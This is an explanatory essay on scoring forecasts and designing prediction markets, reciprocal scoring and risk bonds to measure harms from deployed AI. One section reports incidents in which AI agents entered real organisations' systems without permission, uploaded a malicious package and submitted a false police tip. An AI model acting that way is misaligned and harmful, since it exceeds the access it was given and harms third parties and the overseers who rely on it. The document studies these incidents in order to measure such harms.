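Experiments on individual steps in the causal chain could provide better evidence. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before studies that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. Those studies would produce results within months, and anyone could then score the predictions with a proper scoring rule.

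### The persuasion tournament

Forecasting tournaments score forecasts, at least on questions that resolve soon. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, then debated them in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

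AI specialists gave much higher probabilities of disaster than superforecasters, and months of debate did little to close the gap. The table shows each group's median.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

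The figures for 2030 are far below those in the Delphi study, but the events differ greatly in scale. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe.

Organisers cannot pay forecasters today based on outcomes in 2100, so for long-range questions they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The short-range questions have begun to resolve, and the institute released the first accuracy results in September 2025. Across the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists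 had given 8.6%.

On that question, the superforecasters would receive a Brier penalty of 0.95 and a log penalty of 3.8, compared with 0.84 and 2.5 for the specialists. Across four questions about AI performance, including this one, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while the specialists gave them 24.6%.

These results are a reason to trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress. They are weaker evidence about extinction risk, which also depends on how people use AI systems and whether safeguards work. A specialist could correctly predict fast progress and still be wrong about the danger. The tournament's questions about AI disasters mainly concern future systems.

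### A standing panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. At its launch in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They answer a new set of questions roughly every month.

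The institute had to correct its first report because of how it had asked one question. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, but the report presented the average answers as probabilities of each scenario. A predicted share can be very different from a probability. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and a reader of the report would have taken her answer as a 25% chance of rapid progress.

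The ninth set of questions, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers harm directly. Panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and from AI. They also forecast smaller harmful events, financial losses from cybercrime, the decline of democracy in large economies, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

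Some of these questions will be much easier to score than others. Cybercrime causes losses every year, so the institute can compare forecasts with published figures, although total losses do not show how much of the damage AI caused. The catastrophe question concerns an event too rare to give the institute a useful record of accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, concern benefits. The forecasts suggest that rapid progress could bring a ten-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. The institute's earlier *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeated a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, since repeating questions lets the institute track how opinion changes as new systems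 appear. The long-range questions are about future systems, while cybercrime and smaller harm events can involve systems already in use.

### What the markets ask

Prediction markets pay people directly for being right, but the busiest contracts on AI are about competition between companies. Polymarket and Kalshi let traders bet on which company will have the top-ranked language model on a certain date. Both settle the bets using a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The Wall Street Journal put trading across AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025, less than half of the trading in Polymarket's contract on the next Israeli prime minister.

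Other forecasts concern when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets forecast AGI in the 2030s. AI researchers in a large survey forecast 2047 for a more demanding standard, in which machines outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are calibrated.

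Questions about actual harm are harder to find. Metaculus, where nobody stakes money, has one on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues cite it as evidence that their panel's answers agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That standard is loose, since it would count 2% and 20% as agreeing, and the panel and Metaculus also define harm differently.

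The contracts on model rankings concern systems that people already use or soon will. But a trader can win one by knowing which model users will prefer, without knowing anything about the harm it causes.

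## Scores and contracts for harms from deployed AI

To pay forecasters or traders for being right about harm from AI, someone has to observe the outcome while there are still people to pay. Many questions don't meet both conditions. Nobody can observe how many jobs AI has destroyed, because that depends on how many jobs there would have been without AI. A bet that humans will go extinct can't pay out, because no winner would be left to collect.

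*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a proposal for sponsored markets, handles the first problem by settling contracts on a published number instead of a cause. For example, a contract could depend on how many bookkeepers the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for 2030. The contract's price would reflect AI's effect along with everything else that changes the demand for bookkeepers.

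The table matches mechanisms to harms by how often they occur, how large they can be and whether anyone can settle the question.

| Harm | Example | When someone can settle it | Suitable mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, mostly cheap | An AI agent enters an outside computer system without permission | Within a year, if someone discloses it | Scored forecasts of the number of incidents |
| Rare, costly | A break-in of this kind causes losses above $10 million | Once investigators or courts have estimated the losses | Ladder of loss thresholds, or a capped proportional contract |
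| Cause in dispute | Employers hire fewer bookkeepers | When official statistics appear | Contract on the statistic |
| Catastrophic | AI kills a tenth of humanity | Too late, or never | Short-term indicators and reciprocal scoring |

### A forecast of agent break-ins

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' systems. A sponsor who wanted to know how often this will happen could ask 20 forecasters the following question: "How many organisations had a computer system that an AI agent entered without permission between January 1 and June 30, 2027?" The rules might be:

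| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Entry | The agent got past a password or other access control, or ran its own code on the system. Reading public pages and filling in public forms do not count. |
| Without permission | The organisation had not agreed, and nobody directing the agent meant it to enter that organisation's real system. |
| Counting | Each organisation counts once, however many agents got in. |
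| Evidence | A public statement by the developer, the affected organisation or a government body, or a court finding. |
| Resolution | Three paid reviewers with no stake in the result announce the total on December 31, 2027. |
| Forecast | The probability that the total is at least 1, 4, 10, 30 and 100. |
| Payment | $2,000 × (1 − the average Brier penalty at the five thresholds). |
| Subsidy | At most $40,000 for 20 forecasters, plus the reviewers' fees. |

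Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 98%, 85%, 50%, 15% and 2% for the five thresholds, and the total is 12. Her average penalty is 0.059, so she receives $1,882. Someone who says 50% at every threshold receives $1,500 whatever happens, so only about a quarter of the money rewards knowledge. The sponsor accepts this waste so that forecasters never pay for a bad forecast. A score also suits the question better than a market, because traders would have to tie up their money for up to a year.

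The 2026 disclosures show why the wording matters. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). This breach would clearly count as a harm from deployed AI.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. These cases would count because the testers did not intend the models to enter real systems. A rule that excluded all requested break-ins would have missed them. One model also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. If anyone may upload there, the upload itself would not count, but each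 organisation whose computers ran the package would.

Fortune reported in October 2026 (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*) that another Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July. This incident would not count if the model only filled in a public form, even though the action was plainly unwanted. A sponsor who cares about such cases needs a separate question.

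These incidents also show why the reviewers should wait six months. The Australian government did not learn of the June Medicare breach until September, and the Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip. If the reviewers had settled a question about the first half of 2026 at the end of July, they would have missed the Medicare breach. Even a six-month wait won't reveal a break-in that nobody discloses, so the forecasts cover only confirmed break-ins, and a fall in the total could mean that companies are disclosing less.

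The count treats a harmless login and a billion-dollar theft alike. To cover size, the sponsor could add a market on the largest loss from any one of the counted break-ins, settled a year later from court findings, company accounts and insurers' figures. An LMSR could offer contracts on five ranges:

| Largest loss | Opening price of a $1 contract |
|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | 90 cents |
| $1 million to $10 million | 7 cents |
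| $10 million to $100 million | 2.5 cents |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.4 cents |
| Above $1 billion | 0.1 cents |

With *b* at $5,000, the operator could lose at most about $34,500, which would happen if the loss passed $1 billion and traders had become certain of it. The sponsor's total risk for both parts would be about $74,500.

### Whether reporting laws can settle the count

The reviewers need a steady supply of evidence, and companies may stop making voluntary statements at any time. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* warns against contracts that depend on one company's voluntary disclosure for this reason. Public databases of AI incidents could give the reviewers leads, but they could not settle the count alone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) finds that these databases lack support from companies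 and governments and often omit the details needed to learn from an incident.

Starting in January 2027, New York will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). California has had a 15-day deadline since January 2026, and a similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027.

These duties should help, but they probably can't settle the question alone. An agent that enters a system and does no damage may not have caused a "critical" incident. The deadlines also do little to shorten the time before a company notices what its agent has done. And the reviewers can use a report only if the state publishes it or confirms what it contained. California's law was already in force at the time of the Medicare breach, but whether or not it covered the breach, the Australian government did not hear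 of the breach until September.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American safety-critical industries and found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible. Learning works best when people can report without fear of punishment, but holding companies responsible requires penalties. This conflict would affect any contract based on such reports, and betting on them would give companies and traders another reason to dispute or delay them.

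A reporting system like aviation's might get round this. The Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity to people who file reports. A similar body for AI could receive confidential reports and publish the number of organisations affected without naming any company, since a forecast of a count can be scored from the total alone. The body would have to apply the question's definition of entry, and Wei and Heim note that as of July 2025 there was no agreed definition even of an AI "incident".

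### Catastrophes that nobody can settle

For a catastrophe decades away, a sponsor can pay for forecasts of earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The difficulty is choosing them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose an "evidence ratio", which divides the change that an indicator would make to the average forecast of the catastrophe by the remaining disagreement:

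evidence ratio = |average forecast if the indicator occurs − average forecast if it does not| / (ε + average standard deviation in the two cases),

where ε is a small constant. Suppose a panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 8% if agents enter at least 100 organisations in early 2027, and at 2% if they do not. If the standard deviations are 3 and 1 percentage points, the ratio is about 3. For the result of a baseball game it would be about 0. A high ratio shows only that the panel believes in the link, since nobody can yet check whether the indicator really predicts the catastrophe.

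In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams that do not communicate. Each forecaster's payment depends on the squared difference between her forecast and the other team's median, so the organiser can pay everyone as soon as both teams finish, even for a question about a catastrophe in 2100.

A forecaster does best by reporting what she expects the other team's median to be. If she thinks the other team is honest, careful and as well informed as she is, her report will be close to her own estimate. But if she believes a risk is 20% and expects the other team to say 5%, she does best by reporting 5%.

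Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can also win with little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who receive a prize only if they give the same figure for pandemic deaths over the next century. All three could say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. If the others know that one of the three always does the serious work, and everyone expects such work to produce the same figure, they can expect to win only by doing it too. It is doubtful that serious work on AI would produce the same figure, since specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of debate in the persuasion tournament.

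Private information creates another problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure report should ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But the person who finds it must still persuade enough of her team to change its median forecast.

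### Tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. Two groups competed for prizes, one by being accurate and the other by coming closest to the predictions of a panel of 17 superforecasters. Members of a control group had an equal chance of a prize whatever they predicted. The table shows each group's median error on a scale based on the control group's results, where lower is better.

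| Group | Best single estimate | Five points across the range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Reward for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For single estimates, rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked as well as rewarding accuracy, but it worked slightly less well across the range. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the participants were predicting a more skilled group, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting their equals would have. The superforecasters were also competing to predict real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that a good forecaster's predictions can replace the real outcome in scoring, which is an easier case than two teams predicting each other with no outcome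 to keep either honest.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Nobody could observe what the policies would have done, but the teams also forecast deaths without any sudden change of policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000, close to their 75th percentile. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had reported almost three times as many by the end of September. Seven of the 19 people who answered a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

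The two teams could agree and still be wrong because they had similar evidence and habits of thought. This matters for AI because superforecasters, the usual reference group, underestimated its progress more than specialists did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 7.2% chance to the score that language models later achieved on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, while specialists gave it 25%. Under reciprocal scoring, a specialist who believed 25% but could predict the superforecasters' answer would have done best by reporting 7.2%. That would have raised her Brier penalty from 0.56 to 0.86, an increase nobody would have discovered if the question had been about 2100.

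A sponsor can reduce this danger by using two reference groups, specialists and superforecasters, and publishing both medians instead of paying everyone to converge on a single median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want to pair reciprocal questions with short-term ones that have real answers. They acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

### Sponsored markets on AI

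Reciprocal scoring pays a small panel, but other proposals would use payments to attract traders to public markets. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists pay people who post offers to trade, so that others can buy and sell without moving the price much. It sets four tests for a contract: anyone can check the outcome, the source will keep publishing the figure in the same way, no trader can easily change the figure, and enough people care. The break-in question would do badly on the second test without a reliable reporting system.

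*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* discusses a hypothetical set of 100 Polymarket questions about AI with $1 million of liquidity each, but says the same $100 million could do more if donors spent it on particular forecasting organisations. It also suggests linking forecasts to action. For example, a donor could promise $100 million for defence if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage, and release the money early if a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%.

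However, if a market price triggers the release of defence money, people who want that money have a reason to manipulate the price. Suppose the market is an LMSR that opens at 1% and can lose at most $1 million. Someone could raise the price to 5% and would lose only about $9,000 if no attack came. A trader who still believed 1% could expect to make about $5,400 by pushing the price back, but she would lose about $349,000 if the attack happened. A donor should therefore require the forecast to stay above the threshold for several weeks, or check it against a panel of scored forecasters.

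An Asterisk article argues that more money probably wouldn't produce useful forecasts. It found about $25 million of trading on AI questions and judged the contracts too poor to help anyone make a decision. Experts had also called for markets on health risks, and Kalshi launched weekly COVID-19 contracts in 2021. These contracts attracted an average of only $8,000 each, and no hospital system or government agency seems to have adopted them. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one contract gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a threshold, which they did. The article's author runs a company that provides AI forecasters, a rival product, but the low demand for these contracts is still a serious problem for anyone planning to sponsor similar ones.

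Asterisk found that markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days. Most contracts on AI harms would last that long, so sponsorship might help them more than it would help week-long markets. The finding doesn't show that the extra trading caused the accuracy, and sponsors with similar views could still produce a busy market that adds little information. No subsidy helps a market on extinction because, as a reader of the $100 million proposal commented, nobody has a reason to stake real money on an outcome in which they cannot be paid.

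### AI risk bonds

AI risk bonds would make investors bear part of the cost of an incident. They are modeled on catastrophe bonds, which have passed the risk of natural disasters to investors since the 1990s. An AI developer would sell the bond, and the investors' money would go into an independent account. If a specified incident occurred, the money would go to victims as compensation. Otherwise the investors would get it back with interest.

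The interest rate would show how likely investors thought the incident was. Suppose a one-year bond raises $100 million, safe investments pay 4%, and investors lose everything if the incident occurs. If they care only about their average return and the chance of an incident is *q*, they need to get back $1.04/(1 − *q*) for each dollar invested when there is no incident.

| Chance of the incident | Interest rate investors need |
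|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 9.5% |

A developer that could convince investors its risk was 1% instead of 5% would save about $4.4 million a year. Supporters expect this saving to encourage safety work and openness. They would have independent auditors examine the developer's precautions, because most investors know little about AI.

The weakest part of the proposal is that the developer would choose the incident. Investors might well charge more for a vague definition, but they should accept less interest for a narrow one, because it makes them less likely to lose their money. The cheapest bond for the developer would therefore cover an incident that almost never happens. Supporters disagree, and say that investors would demand more interest if the definition were too narrow. A regulator or a representative of likely victims would need to write the definition instead of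 the developer.

The bond would also weaken the developer's incentive to be careful after the sale, because investors would pay for the first $100 million of harm. The developer could keep some of that incentive by paying the first $20 million itself. The payout would be capped, as with any binary contract, so victims of a $3 billion incident would share only $100 million. Each dollar of cover from the bond needs a dollar in the account, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated policies. But because the money is already in the account, victims would not have to worry about whether an insurer could pay.

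### Payouts that reward causing harm

Anyone who holds a contract that pays out on a break-in profits if one happens, and so might cause one. *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* (lsusr, 2022) argues that a market works only while changing the outcome costs more than people could make by doing so. Low-priced contracts are especially risky because they offer the largest return to someone who can cause the event. Break-ins by AI agents may cost little to cause, since a person could give an agent loose instructions and too much access, then call the result an accident.

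The reply depends on a payoff bound. In the design above, a single extra break-in can push the total past only one threshold, which gains a forecaster at most $400. On an exchange, a limit of 10,000 contracts would cap the profit of someone who bought at 2 cents at $9,800, though she could get around the limit by using several accounts. The LMSR operator's maximum loss limits how much all accounts together can win from the operator, but they can also win money from other traders. A contract with an open-ended payoff, which Taleb prefers, would be the most dangerous because it would pay an attacker more for doing more damage.

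*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies payments that remove the incentive completely. In the break-in design, the sponsor could pay each forecaster another $400 for every threshold that the total did not reach. This extra payment doesn't depend on her forecast, so honesty remains her best strategy. She also never gains from the total passing a threshold. The sponsor's maximum cost would double to $80,000.

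The extra cost grows with the number of forecasters because the sponsor has to protect against each of them. Shi and colleagues prove that with *n* participants, any mechanism that never rewards harm can cost roughly *n* times as much, in the worst case, as one without that protection. An LMSR is cheaper because the sponsor pays only once for the group's total improvement, but this lets some traders profit from the break-in.

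Bets can also reward prevention. In a comment on the post, lsusr suggests buying shares in the outcome one doesn't want. If a sponsor buys contracts that pay out after a break-in, the sellers make money when no break-in happens, so sellers who can improve security have a reason to do so.

### Insiders and developers

Employees of the company whose agent caused an undisclosed break-in are the people most likely to know about it. If they are allowed to trade, they can take money from traders who haven't heard, and those traders may stop trading. If their employer or the exchange bars them, the price won't reflect what they know. Yoav Ravid, commenting on lsusr's post, distinguished inside knowledge, which should be welcome in a market, from the power to change the outcome, which a market should not reward. At an AI company, an engineer may have both, and a manager who knows about an incident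 may also decide when to announce it.

A company could instead ask its staff for confidential forecasts, pay them a flat fee, and publish the combined forecast and its track record. This avoids betting against outsiders and does not depend on a payoff bound. A limit on holdings would reduce what insiders could take from other traders, but the market would still lack the information of anyone barred from trading. A company might publish the staff forecast only when it looks reassuring, so the sponsor should fix the publication dates in advance.

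A developer might also trade to make its systems look safe. In the market on losses from break-ins, it could push the estimated chance of a loss above $1 million from 10% to 1%. It could lose at most about $11,500, which is trivial for a large AI company. Other traders would have a good reason to correct the price, since a trader who believed the chance was 10% could expect to make about $720 by moving it back, while risking less than $480. But the developer could push the price down again each time, and a few interested traders might run out of money first.

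A limit on each trader's holdings stops a developer from doing this indefinitely, provided that the developer can't trade through others. A scored panel needs no such limit, because developers don't take part. Under either arrangement, a developer can still influence resolution by delaying its disclosures until the reviewers have finished. A developer that had bet on few break-ins would make money from the delay, so a sponsor should not let developers bet on questions that depend on their own disclosures.

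### Forecasting what a release would cause

A regulator may want to know whether releasing a new model would lead to break-ins. A forecast of the chance of a break-in if the company releases the model would not measure the effect of release alone, because it would also reflect the company's reasons for releasing it.

Suppose half of a company's models are sound, with a 1% chance of a break-in after release, and half are flawed, with a 20% chance. Outsiders cannot tell them apart. The company releases all the sound models, but its checks stop 90% of the flawed ones. Ten of every 11 released models are then sound, so the correct forecast of a break-in, conditional on release, is 2.7%. If a regulator forced the company to release a model without checking it, the chance would be 10.5%.

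Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with mask mandates. Governments may be most likely to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths under a mandate even if she thinks masks save lives. They avoid this by asking forecasters what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe the answer for a policy that doesn't take effect, so they use reciprocal scoring.

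Decision markets are designed to use real outcomes. A company could open one market on break-ins by version A of an agent and another on version B, release the version with the lower forecast, and cancel all bets on the other. But this rule gives traders a reason to lie. Suppose the market prices imply a risk of 20% for A and 2% for B, while a trader knows that the true figures are 12% and 1%. Each market is an LMSR with *b* at $100. If she corrects both prices, the company releases B and she expects to earn 31 cents. If she instead corrects A's price to 12% and raises B's to 15%, the company releases A, which is 12 times as likely to break in. It cancels her false bet on B, and she expects to earn $2.26 on A.

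The known remedy is to choose at random, with most of the probability on the better option and some on every other option. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain that the market must also divide each payoff by the probability of the option chosen. If the company has a 5% chance of releasing A, payoffs in A's market are 20 times as large. On average, the larger payoff offsets the smaller chance of release, so a trader who considers only the current trade does best by being honest about both versions. The random choice also removes the link between release and the company's private reasons.

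This remedy weakens the payoff bound. With *b* at $100 and an opening price of 50%, the operator's maximum loss in A's market rises from $69 to $1,386, and it grows as A's chance of release shrinks. If traders buy shares in advance, the operator's loss has no maximum. Each share costs at most $1 but pays $20 if the company releases A and the stated outcome occurs, and traders can buy any number of shares. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk.

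Few companies or regulators would accept even a small chance of releasing a model they believe is dangerous. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that when several forecasters compete, a decision maker can leave catastrophic options out of the random choice and still reward honest forecasts for the options that remain. A company could use this to choose between two sets of restrictions on an agent, both of which it already considers acceptable. It would still have no scored forecast of what would happen if it released the agent without restrictions.
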